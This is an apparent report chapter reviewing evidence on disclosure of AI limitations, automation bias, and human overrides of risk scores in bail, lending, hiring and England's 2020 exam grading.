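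Tan's October 2026 statement is much clearer about the limits. Tan writes that "a monotonicity guarantee is not a fairness guarantee", because the constraint fixes the direction in which each input moves the score but does not control calibration or error rates across groups. Tan wants those assessed separately. The statement also credits the constraint with protecting borrowers, since reducing their debt cannot worsen their score. Because Tan used only simulated data, this is a reasoned warning rather than a finding. Unlike the warning by Sivaraman and colleagues, though, it tells lenders what to check next.

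The statement by Liu and colleagues was shorter than most but not unusual in tone. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers at the conference. They averaged 169 words. About 10 percent of all papers and 25 percent of theory papers effectively opted out, for example by stating that the requirement did not apply. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. These counts are crude because "positive" and "negative" also have technical uses in machine learning, but synonyms of "strength" also outnumbered synonyms of "limitation" by about two to one.

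Nanayakkara and colleagues (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the statements closely. Bias or fairness came up in 24 percent. In 9 percent, researchers reasoned that theoretical work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences, though some claimed only that it would do no direct harm, much as Liu and colleagues did. In one statement, researchers wrote that their method for recovering signals could inherit biases from the model it takes as input, which is nearly the same concern as the warning about wrappers.

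Nanayakkara and colleagues also looked at who researchers said should act on their recommendations. In 7 percent of statements, researchers recommended something without saying who should do it. Sivaraman and colleagues at least name the user as the person who should act.

Researchers had little reason to write more. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), NeurIPS would not reject a paper solely because of its impact statement. Reviewers could flag ethical concerns, and the organisers sent 13 flagged, technically strong papers to ethics advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the researchers revised the statement or removed problematic data.

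NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist in 2021. A later checklist, from the language-processing conference EMNLP, shows that this format has problems too. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed the answers for papers accepted in 2025. In the main track, 53 percent of authors did not report discussing any potential risks of their work. When authors answered "no" to a question and had to explain why, about 45 percent wrote ten words or fewer, or nothing. A short explanation can be adequate, so that figure probably overstates the problem. But some "yes" answers were also inadequate, because the authors pointed to a limitations section that discussed only technical details.

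### Model cards and instructions for use

Research papers rarely reach the people who deploy a model. The best-known document written for them is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. Developers use it to describe what a model is for, how they trained and tested it, and where it may fail. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, encourages them to write one.

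In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed the 32,111 cards on the site in October 2022. About 74 percent had a section on training, but only 17 percent had one on limitations and 15 percent on evaluation. Of the cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 39 percent had a limitations section. Developers who reported test results tended to give one figure for the whole test set, which can hide a high error rate in one group.

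There is little sign of improvement since then. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used software to extract standard information about 97,940 models on the same site, each with more than 100 downloads. The software found limitations for about 17 percent of them and a safety-risk assessment for about 10 percent. The figure for limitations is similar to the earlier one, but the two are only roughly comparable because the samples differ and the software may have missed some text.

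Smaller studies looked at the cards' content in more detail. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 cards and found that more than 90 percent covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs. Many mentioned limitations, bias or safety, but few discussed them in depth. *Learning From the Best* (2026) searched 18 popular cards for keywords and found that 12 mentioned intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. Few models on Hugging Face score loan applicants, and lenders rarely publish the models they use, so lenders' internal documents may be much better or worse than these cards.

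Some developers do warn about inherited bias. Liang and colleagues quote a card for a model built by further training BERT, an older language model. In the card, the developers warn that their model may have the same biases as BERT. Like the warning about wrappers, this tells readers of a possible problem but not its size or direction.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether better model cards affect downloads. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking about 40 minutes for each. They compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models. Downloads increased moderately after the new cards were added, but the study did not measure whether people used the models more carefully. A frank account of a model's limits could deter people it doesn't suit, but a long and professional-looking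 card might also attract them.

The EU's AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and requires their providers to supply instructions for use. These must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, and human oversight measures. They must also cover performance for specific groups, but only "when appropriate". The instructions are for the organisation that deploys the system, which then decides what to tell its loan officers.

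The Act does not mention monotone constraints, but a provider might still describe them because the instructions must help the organisation interpret the system's output. The accuracy figures for a wrapped model should describe the wrapped scores. Liang and colleagues measured how complete model cards are, but nobody seems to have done the same for these instructions.

### Whether warnings change what people do

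Even a complete disclosure helps only if people act on it. One obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The AI Act requires providers to help the people overseeing a high-risk system stay aware of this tendency.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people correct a model's mistakes more often when they can see how it works. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression, a model that multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results. Some participants saw those numbers, while others got the same predictions from a black box. In the first three experiments, the model used either two inputs or eight.

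Most of the apartments were ordinary, but the researchers included a few on which the model was badly wrong. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, no matter how few bedrooms the apartment had, so its prediction was far too high.

| Experiment | People | Design | Effect of a visible model on the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | people corrected the error less |
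| 2 | 750 | prices cut to a tenth | people corrected the error less |
| 3 | 1,000 | people gave their own estimates before they saw the model | no clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | half the people saw a warning on unusual apartments | people corrected the error less without the warning; no clear difference with it |

On ordinary apartments, people followed the two-input model, whose workings they could see, no more closely than the eight-input model, whose workings were hidden. Their adjustments made the estimates worse on average, so they would have done better to follow either model exactly. On the three-bathroom apartment, where they needed to depart from the model, those who could see how it worked departed from it less in three of the four experiments. The difference, calculated from the published test statistics, was about a fifth of a standard deviation in the first experiment and about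 a third in the second and fourth. These effects are modest but would matter across thousands of decisions.

The first two experiments also included people who had no model. They did worse than those who had one on ordinary apartments, but better on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model overpriced. This is what one would expect from automation bias, although Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues describe it as anchoring, in which people shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen.

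They think the visible model distracted people with extra figures, so fewer noticed the odd mix of rooms. The fourth experiment supports this. People were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked to take it into account. The warning moved their estimates away from the model's by about a third of a standard deviation, and the disadvantage of the visible model largely disappeared. The third experiment suggests that having people commit to their own estimate first could also help, but the evidence is weaker because other parts of the procedure changed too.

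People's reported trust was a poor guide to their behavior. In the first experiment, they reported slightly more confidence in the visible two-input model than in the hidden eight-input one (a quarter of a point on a five-point scale), but they followed both equally closely. The second experiment found no clear difference in confidence. A survey showing that loan officers trust a monotone model would therefore be weak evidence that they rely on it more.

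These participants were members of the public who earned at most $2.50 and had no stake in the price of the apartment. Loan officers have more experience and more reason to be careful, but they also have managers who may question every departure from the score. In three of the experiments, participants learned how accurate the model was by comparing its predictions with actual prices during practice. None of the experiments tested the effect of telling people the model's error rate.

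### What the experiments imply for monotone models

The apartment model was itself monotone, though Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not set out to study this. A linear regression's prediction always moves in one direction as an input rises, and this model predicted a higher price for every extra bathroom. Most people would accept that rule as sensible, but it caused the large error, because the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, even those a one-bedroom apartment hardly needs. A wrapper that enforced the same rule would not have changed the prediction.

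A wrapper can provide one kind of warning without extra work by reporting how much it changed each score. A large correction shows that the network behaved strangely near this applicant, so a loan officer could look more closely. But the wrapper would report no correction for the three-bathroom apartment. Reporting every correction could also be useless. On Heart Disease, where nearly every case had a violation, a wrapper might flag a large share of patients, so a hospital would have to flag only the largest corrections.

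Warnings about unusual cases are even less suited to finding bias against a group. The apartment was visibly odd once someone pointed it out, but an applicant whose score is too low because of a postcode can look ordinary, as can other applicants from that postcode. The pattern appears only when someone compares many decisions, which a loan officer reviewing one application at a time cannot do. An officer who reads that the model may reinforce bias still doesn't know which scores to change or by how much. Raising every score from a suspect postcode would be a policy decision for the lender, and in the US it could break the law if the postcode is a close proxy for race.

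The organisation is therefore the most important audience for the warning by Sivaraman and colleagues. It can measure error rates by group, change the model or refuse to use it. Warning the loan officer is useful mainly for catching individual errors, and the apartment experiments suggest that a specific warning about the case works better than showing the whole model.

Whether people trust monotone models too much because they look sensible remains mostly untested. The nearest evidence comes from the apartment experiments. The eight-input model gave a lower price for more rooms in total, to offset its other inputs, and the researchers suspect that this confused people. In the first two experiments, people who could see this model strayed further from its predictions on ordinary apartments than the other groups did, and their own estimates were less accurate. This may mean that people follow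 a model more closely when every input moves the result in the direction they expect, but this group also had eight numbers to read instead of two, and the researchers noticed the pattern only after the fact.

No published experiment seems to have compared people who were told that a model is monotone with people who were not. In a simple version, loan officers would all see the same scores, but only half would be told that the score never falls as income rises. Some scores would be wrong for a reason unrelated to income, and the applicant's file would contain evidence of the mistake. If the officers who knew about the guarantee corrected fewer of those errors, knowing about it would have made them trust the model where they should not.

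## Studies of people deciding with, without and against a score

Sivaraman and colleagues were most concerned about models that replace people. Whether replacing people does harm depends on how well they decide without a model and what they do with a score when they have one. Researchers have studied both questions in courts, clinics and personnel offices, but nearly all their evidence concerns scoring systems in general. Some of the court systems are checklists that add points for each risk factor. Such checklists are normally monotone in the factors they count, but nobody compared them with non-monotone versions, so these studies can't show what monotonicity contributes.

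The answer also depends on which two of three things a study compares: a person alone, a model alone, and a person with the model's advice. A model may predict better than judges but fail to improve their decisions because they ignore it. Its advice may also improve their decisions but still leave them less accurate than the model alone, in which case human review makes the court's decisions less accurate.

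### Clinical and statistical prediction

The oldest evidence compares people alone with formulas alone, and it favours the formulas. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, and the rules did at least as well in almost all of them. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies and found that the statistical predictions were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the statistical predictions were clearly better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, and the clinicians' were clearly better in 6 to 16 percent. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

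Part of the explanation is that a formula gives identical patients the same prediction. A clinician may give them different predictions, at least one of which must be inaccurate. More information doesn't always help people. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when they had interviewed the patient, which weakens the argument for loan officers based on their ability to meet the applicant.

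The average advantage was modest, though, and ties were common. These studies could also check each prediction against an outcome, which lenders and judges often can't do because their own decisions determine which outcomes they later observe.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and a court never learns whether the defendants it jailed would have come back for trial. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it can make a model look better than it is. Suppose a judge jails defendants who make threats in the courtroom, which the case file doesn't record. A model that uses only the case files would release those defendants if their files were clean. Few of the defendants with clean files whom the judge released got into trouble, so the model appears to be right, but the judge had released only the ones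 who made no threats.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, dealt with this by using differences between judges. They studied several hundred thousand bail decisions in New York City, where chance largely determines which judge hears a case. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 of every 100 defendants, and a strict judge 70 of every 100 similar defendants. The behaviour of the lenient judge's 90 after release is on record, so the researchers can have the model choose the 20 riskiest of them to jail. They can then compare the remaining 70 with the 70 the strict judge released, without guessing anyone's outcome. With this method, the model can jail more people than the lenient judge did but can't release anyone that judge jailed.

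"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimated that an ensemble of boosted trees could cut crime by up to about 25 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to about 42 percent without more crime. "Crime" in the main analysis meant failing to appear in court. The paper also found that these gains were possible with smaller racial disparities in jailing. This is the strongest modern evidence for a model over a person working alone, but it comes from a simulation in which no judge used the model. The largest estimates also depend on inferring how jailed defendants would have behaved from similar defendants who went free.

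Ashesh Rambachan later studied pretrial decisions in the same city and estimated that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?*

### Judges who override the algorithm

Courts and lenders usually give a model's score to a person who may depart from it, so the most informative thing to study is the override, a decision against the system's recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined overrides in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where judges used one version of a risk assessment from 2016 to early 2020. The tool adds up points for factors such as prior convictions and pending charges. It recommended release in about 84 percent of cases and detention in the rest. Judges overrode 18 percent of all recommendations,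 including 12 percent of those to release and more than half of those to detain.

A judge who overrides the algorithm may disagree with it about who is risky, or may only want to release more people than its designers did. Angelova and colleagues separate these reasons by holding the release rate fixed. If a judge releases 80 percent of defendants, they ask what the misconduct rate would have been if the algorithm had released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again.

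Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so the selective labels problem applies here too. The researchers compared judges who released different shares of the defendants below a given score. The more of these defendants a judge releases, the fewer outcomes are missing. The researchers then extended the trend to a hypothetical judge who releases them all. The estimate depends heavily on that extrapolation. Without any assumptions about the jailed defendants, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0 to 98 percent.

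With the extension, 90 percent of judges did not beat the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 percent beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70 percent of judges did no better than if they had chosen whom to override at random. On average, overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones, which makes it less likely that the weaker judges were pursuing a different goal.

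Both kinds of judge overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who were similar on the factors it used. They differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After a hearing for a different defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the weaker judges detained more low-risk people, with no detectable change in misconduct.

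A court could not easily have picked out the better judges beforehand. They were similar to the other judges in demographics, politics and experience, although fewer had worked in law enforcement. The setting may also have made it harder for judges to decide well. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, the hearing usually took under five minutes, and the prosecutor was almost never there.

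Other professions show a similar pattern. Angelova and colleagues cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li, who found that hiring managers who often overrode a job test made worse hires. They also cite a study in which radiologists given an algorithm's predictions were no more accurate on average unless they also had information about the patient's context. Not all departures are mistakes, however. Doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more.

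### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) had a stronger design and reached a seemingly opposite result. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the researchers randomised whether a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when choosing between cash bail and release on a signature, which requires no deposit. The PSA score is based on age and nine facts about criminal history, but not race or sex. The analysis uses interim data on 1,891 cases.

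| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Score recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge and score disagreed | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The judge agreed with the score more often after seeing it, but required cash bail at almost the same rate. To find out whether the decisions got better, Ben-Michael and colleagues count two errors. The first is releasing on a signature someone who then misses court or commits a crime. The second is demanding cash from someone who would have done neither without it, and nobody can observe that error directly.

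Randomisation solves the problem. The share of arrestees who would behave well if released on a signature is the same, on average, in both columns of the table. The judge either releases these people, which is on record, or demands cash from them. So

change in unnecessary cash bail = −(change in correct releases).

If the score raised by 2 percentage points the share of arrestees who were released on a signature and behaved well, it must have lowered the share given cash bail unnecessarily by the same amount. This is true regardless of how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature, provided that the score affects arrestees only through the judge's decision. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, for the whole sample or by race or sex. An earlier analysis of preliminary data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai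 and Jiang, 2020), had suggested that the score might lead the judge to make fewer unnecessarily harsh decisions about women and to be stricter with men rated as risky.

The trial had no group in which the score decided alone, but the data still narrow down how well it could have done. Cases where the judge and the score agreed cancel out in a comparison of the two, because both were right or both were wrong. Where the judge released someone and the score recommended cash, the outcome is on record. The outcome is unknown only where the judge demanded cash and the score recommended release, which happened in 9.4 percent of cases when judges decided without the score and 7.4 percent when they had it. The researchers worked out the best and worst possibilities for these people.

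Even in the best case for the score, following it alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail far more often than the judge's decisions did, without clearly reducing missed misconduct. This pattern was particularly strong for non-white arrestees, even though the score doesn't use race.

The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an openly available language model from 2024, and asked it to decide as a judge in Dane County. It too was harsher than the judge and made more errors overall. This test covered only one old model, with one prompt and a dozen facts per person, and newer models might do much better.

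### Why the bail studies disagree

Differences in leniency explain most of the conflict. The PSA recommended cash bail for about 36 percent of people, and the judge required it for about 25 percent. Most arrestees stay out of trouble, so a stricter rule will usually make more errors if both kinds of error count equally.

The measure can favour leniency far too heavily. About 5 percent of the arrestees in the trial were involved in new violent crime. Releasing everyone on a signature would have produced fewer errors on that outcome than the judge made, unless it raised that figure above 12.6 percent. Few people would count one unnecessary demand for cash as equal to one violent crime, so Ben-Michael and colleagues also varied the weights. The judge alone was preferable to the score alone if an unnecessary demand for cash mattered at least 0.35 times as much as a missed violent crime, or at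 least 1.63 times as much as a missed court date. Below those weights the data did not show which was better, and they did not show the score to be better at any weight between 0.01 and 100.

Angelova and colleagues matched release rates to remove leniency from the comparison, so they tested only who ranks defendants better. The PSA may rank people better than the Wisconsin judge but still recommend worse decisions because its cut-off is too low. The county could test this by moving the cut-off until the score recommended cash bail for 25 percent of people. A lender should likewise compare its loan officers and its model at equal approval rates before concluding that either decides better.

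The studies also differed in their tools, cities and definitions of a harsh decision, and some people in Wisconsin paid their bail and were released. Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges with a far more flexible model than the PSA, although in the mid-Atlantic city the simple point score predicted misconduct almost as well as boosted trees.

Dyevre (2026) reviews this literature in *Man and Machine* and concludes that algorithmic aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The potential gain in Wisconsin may have been small. Ben-Michael and colleagues searched for the best rule for when to show the judge the score, and found that it was to show it only in cases with many risk factors. This would have cut the error rate for new crimes by just one percentage point. They required the rule to be monotone in the three risk scores, a constraint rarely used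 in this field.

### Departures that widen a gap

An override can also change who benefits from a score. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a Kentucky law of June 2011. Judges could already see whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. The law added a recommendation not to require money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk, which judges could reject by saying a few words. Albright compared how decisions changed in low- and moderate-risk cases with how they changed in high-risk cases, which got no recommendation. Decisions without money bail became about 15 percentage points more common, from a base of roughly 30 percent.

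The method of prediction had not changed, so the recommendation seems to have worked by protecting judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the advice can share the blame with the legislature. Some judges had not looked at the risk levels until the law required it. After adjusting for this, Albright (2025) puts the relative increase at 30 to 40 percent for cases near the cut-off. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, also found signs that judges use advice for protection. Just before an election, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They returned to their usual rate soon after, and defendants' misconduct changed little.

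In a sample of about 142,000 cases, the Kentucky recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Albright also calculated what would have happened if the recommendations had taken effect automatically. The last column of the table below shows the adverse impact ratio (AIR), with lenient bail as the favourable decision.

| | Black defendants with lenient bail | White defendants with lenient bail | Gap | AIR |
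|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 29.8% | 31.2% | 1.4 points | 0.96 |
| After it, judges deciding | 36.7% | 46.0% | 9.3 points | 0.80 |
| After it, if automatic | 91.5% | 94.8% | 3.3 points | 0.97 |

The disparity grew by both measures when people used the advice, and most of the growth came from decisions that did not follow it. An auditor who examined only the scores would have found a gap of 3.3 points. Both groups got lenient bail more often than before, so Black defendants were worse off only relative to white defendants.

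The racial difference arose mainly because judges in counties with many Black defendants followed the recommendation less for everyone, not because individual judges treated Black defendants worse. When Albright allowed each judge a separate response to the law, the difference shrank by 75 percent and was no longer statistically significant. It is unclear why those judges responded less, and the link between a county's share of Black defendants and its judges' response weakens after accounting for whether the county is rural. The 2025 version of the study has no separate section on race, so the racial result deserves some caution.

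Automatic recommendations would also have done much more than remove the reviewer. More than 90 percent of defendants would have avoided money bail, compared with well under half when judges decided. Some of the improvement in the ratio comes from that general leniency, because two rates close to 100 percent can't be far apart.

Reviewers can also narrow a gap. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline see a risk score and decide which reports to investigate. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found in 2022 that the score alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children, and that the workers' decisions reduced it to 9 points. In interviews, the workers said they weighed the whole report and adjusted for things the score missed. They had details of the specific allegation, while the Kentucky judges had a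 phone call of a few minutes.

### Experiments with biased advice

In the field it is hard to tell whether a score is biased or whether the person using it is correcting it, but experimenters can control both. In the 2019 study *Disparate Interactions*, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to estimate the risk that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. People who saw an algorithm's estimate were more accurate than those who did not, but less accurate than the algorithm alone. The same high score also raised their estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones. The participants were members of the public, and their estimates had no consequences for anyone.

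Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested Dutch citizens and then civil servants, using decisions about whether to renew a teacher's contract. They found no evidence of automation bias, in the sense that people did not follow an algorithm more than identical advice from a human expert in any of the three experiments. In the second experiment, with 904 citizens, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. This effect did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. That experiment took place shortly after a Dutch scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more careful. Their explanation is plausible but untested, and the effect among citizens may also have been weaker than it seemed.

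The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the experiment closest to lending and reported it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The participants were 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources in Italy and Germany, who each chose between two applicants twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

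About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality. The rest had a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told people with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much importance it gave each characteristic. This warning was far more specific than the one Sivaraman and colleagues gave.

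The warning did not protect the applicants. Without AI, the professionals tended to choose women over men. This preference disappeared with the fair model and reversed with the generic model. The generic model also biased their choices against Italians, while the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory generic model.

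They hardly followed either. Even when the model strongly preferred one applicant, people chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, but they earned no more with AI than without it. This weak reliance still passed the bias on to their choices.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people used overrides to favour the kinds of applicant they liked. The professionals' own preferences did influence their choices, but the influence was equally strong with the fair model, the generic model and no model. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They asked for guidance on when to override and wanted to know how their past decisions had turned out.

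Practice alone may not teach people to spot bad advice. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

### Language models as advisers

Unlike a loan score, a language model can produce reasons for its recommendation, so reviewers might rely on it more. Researchers at the University of Washington tested how much biased advice of this kind influences hiring. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants picked three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and names and affiliations such as "Asian Student Union Treasurer" signalled their race. Participants first chose without AI, then with advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

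*BiasLab* (2026) summarises a study in which people chose candidates of different races at equal rates without AI, but picked the candidates favoured by biased AI advice up to 90 percent of the time. Bias fell by 13 percent when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations.

This is much stronger reliance than the 55 percent in the European experiment, probably in large part because of the study's design. Participants chose three of four equally good candidates, so they had no good reason to leave out any particular one and lost nothing by following the advice. In the European experiment, the applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score, which gave people grounds to disagree. Real shortlists contain both kinds of choice, and biased advice is likely to matter most among candidates who are hard to separate. The researchers simulated the AI's advice to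 control how biased it was, so the 90 percent measures people's reactions, not the bias of any actual product.

Tests of actual models show that the bias can be hard to see. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested ChatGPT as a hiring manager. Given the same résumé, ChatGPT was more likely to hire a woman and rated her as better qualified, but recommended lower pay. A manager who checked only the hiring decisions would see no disadvantage for women. *BiasLab* found that every model it tested favoured using AI in hiring, which is a reason for managers to be cautious about asking a model whether to do so.

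In medicine, too, access to an accurate model doesn't guarantee better decisions. In a 2024 randomised trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through diagnostic cases with or without GPT-4, then a leading language model. The two groups scored about the same, 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while the model alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The cases were written summaries, which suit a language model, and nobody had to examine a patient. Still, the doctors who had GPT-4 often did not use the better answer it could give them.

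### When a reviewer helps

A reviewer improves accuracy when they have relevant information that the model lacks and can tell it apart from noise. The best tenth of the mid-Atlantic judges did this, and the Allegheny workers may have. Most reviewers in these studies did not, and letting them override the model made decisions worse or no better. An institution can't tell from a reviewer's experience or confidence whether they will improve accuracy, so it has to check how their decisions turn out.

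Lenders can do part of this easily. If a loan officer approves applicants whom the model would refuse, the lender can see whether they repay and compare them with applicants who scored just above the cut-off. But it can't see whether applicants whom the model would accept and the officer refuses would have repaid. To find out, it could approve a small random sample of them and wait for the results. Some would default, but without such a sample the selective labels problem hides the officer's most harmful mistakes, including any that fall mostly on one group.

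Fairness is harder to achieve through case-by-case review because a bias against one postcode rarely shows in a single file. In the European experiment, people passed on a bias even after an explicit warning. Overrides can also create a new gap between groups, as they did in Kentucky. A lender that relies on human review for fairness should therefore measure the gap in final decisions as well as in scores.

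Human review also weakens a monotone wrapper's guarantee, which covers both scores and decisions when the cut-off is fixed but only scores once officers can override them. Two applicants may match on everything except income and both get 0.72, as in the earlier upper-envelope example. If one officer approves the applicant on $40,000 and another refuses the one on $50,000, the lender gets the kind of arbitrary outcome it installed the wrapper to prevent. If officers overrode scores at the mid-Atlantic judges' rate of 18 percent, this could happen often. A lender could limit the damage by requiring officers to give a reason unrelated to the constrained inputs, and by periodically checking whether approvals still rise with income among otherwise similar applicants.

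## Inquiries into automated decisions that went wrong

Judges and loan officers who see a score can usually reject it, but some public bodies have let a rule's decisions take effect with little or no review. When those decisions went wrong, auditors, courts and commissions of inquiry got access to files and witnesses that researchers rarely see. Their reports are good evidence of how automated decisions fail but not of how often, because systems that work well don't prompt inquiries. Few of the reports compare the system's mistakes with those of the staff it replaced.

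None of the best-known cases involved a monotone wrapper, and several did not involve machine learning. The closest is the method England used to set students' grades in 2020, which kept each school's students in the order their teachers had ranked them.

### England's school grades in 2020

In March 2020, because of the coronavirus, the government cancelled the summer exams, including A levels, which largely determine who gets into which university. The exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers for the grade each student would most likely have got in each subject and a ranking of the students in their school. Ofqual published its method on results day in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*.

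Ofqual had a good reason not to use the teachers' grades unadjusted. Those grades would have raised the share of A*s, the highest grade, from 7.7 to 13.9 percent in one year, and some schools had been more generous than others. So Ofqual kept the teachers' rankings and, except in small classes, ignored their grades.

For each school and subject, Ofqual first predicted what share of this year's students should get grade k or better:

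P = c + r(q − p).

Here c is the share who got grade k or better at that school in recent years. The other terms adjust for changes in the students. The shares predicted from exam results at 16, using national patterns, are q for this year's students and p for the earlier ones. The factor r is the proportion of students whose results at 16 are on record, in whichever of the two groups it is lower. In Ofqual's example, 6.7 percent of a school's past students had earned an A*, and the adjustment raised this to 7.9 percent. In a class of 35 that is 2.8 students, so the three the teachers ranked highest got an A*.

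Ofqual then gave every student a notional mark that rose with rank and used these marks to set national grade boundaries. Moving up the ranking within a school and subject could therefore never lower a student's grade. This made the rule monotone in rank, although it did far more than a wrapper does.

Keeping students in order within each school does not make grades comparable between schools. Suppose two schools each have ten students, and both groups would have earned the same set of exam marks this year, from 95 down to 50 in steps of five. In the past, 40 percent of students at the first school got an A, against 10 percent at the second. If neither school's intake has changed, q equals p and each school gets the same share of As as before. The top four students at the first school get an A, but only the top student at the second does. A student at the first school who would have scored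 80 therefore gets an A, while a student at the second who would have scored 90 does not. The old gap of 30 percentage points is carried forward in full, even though no student is graded out of order within their school.

The second school could get more As if its students had arrived with better results. Suppose those results raised the national prediction from 15 to 25 percent and r was 0.8. The school's predicted share would rise from 10 to 18 percent, or about two students. If the school had only improved its teaching, the prediction would not change, because the formula has no term for teaching quality.

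Past results are a poor guide to grades in a class of four, so Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades in small classes and used them alone in the smallest. In mathematics, where 9 percent of schools had so few students, the share of grades at A or above was 0.4 percentage points higher than the statistical prediction. In music, where 69 percent of schools had so few students, it was 17.5 points higher.

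This exception probably helped private schools, which tend to have smaller classes. The following table shows the percentage of A-level entries graded A or higher. The gap and the ratio are calculated from Ofqual's figures.

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent schools | 45.8 | 43.9 | 48.6 |
| Sixth-form, further education and tertiary colleges | 21.6 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Gap, in percentage points | 24.2 | 23.4 | 27.8 |
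| Colleges' rate divided by independent schools' rate | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

By both measures, the disparity was larger under the calculated grades than under the previous year's exams. State grammar schools, which select their students and have strong past results, gained only 1.2 points, so a good record alone does not explain the independent schools' rise of 4.7. Ofqual regarded the differences between types of school as normal variation, and changes in which students entered may explain some of them. But no type of school's results had changed by more than 1.9 points the year before.

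Ofqual also compared results by sex, ethnicity, poverty and other characteristics with those of 2018 and 2019, and found no evidence that the new process had introduced bias. Like the lender's test against past default rates, this comparison cannot detect bias carried forward from earlier years. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), a review of the grading in all four UK nations, notes that such analyses assumed only that gaps between groups should not widen. There was little public discussion beforehand of how schools' past results might affect that year's students.

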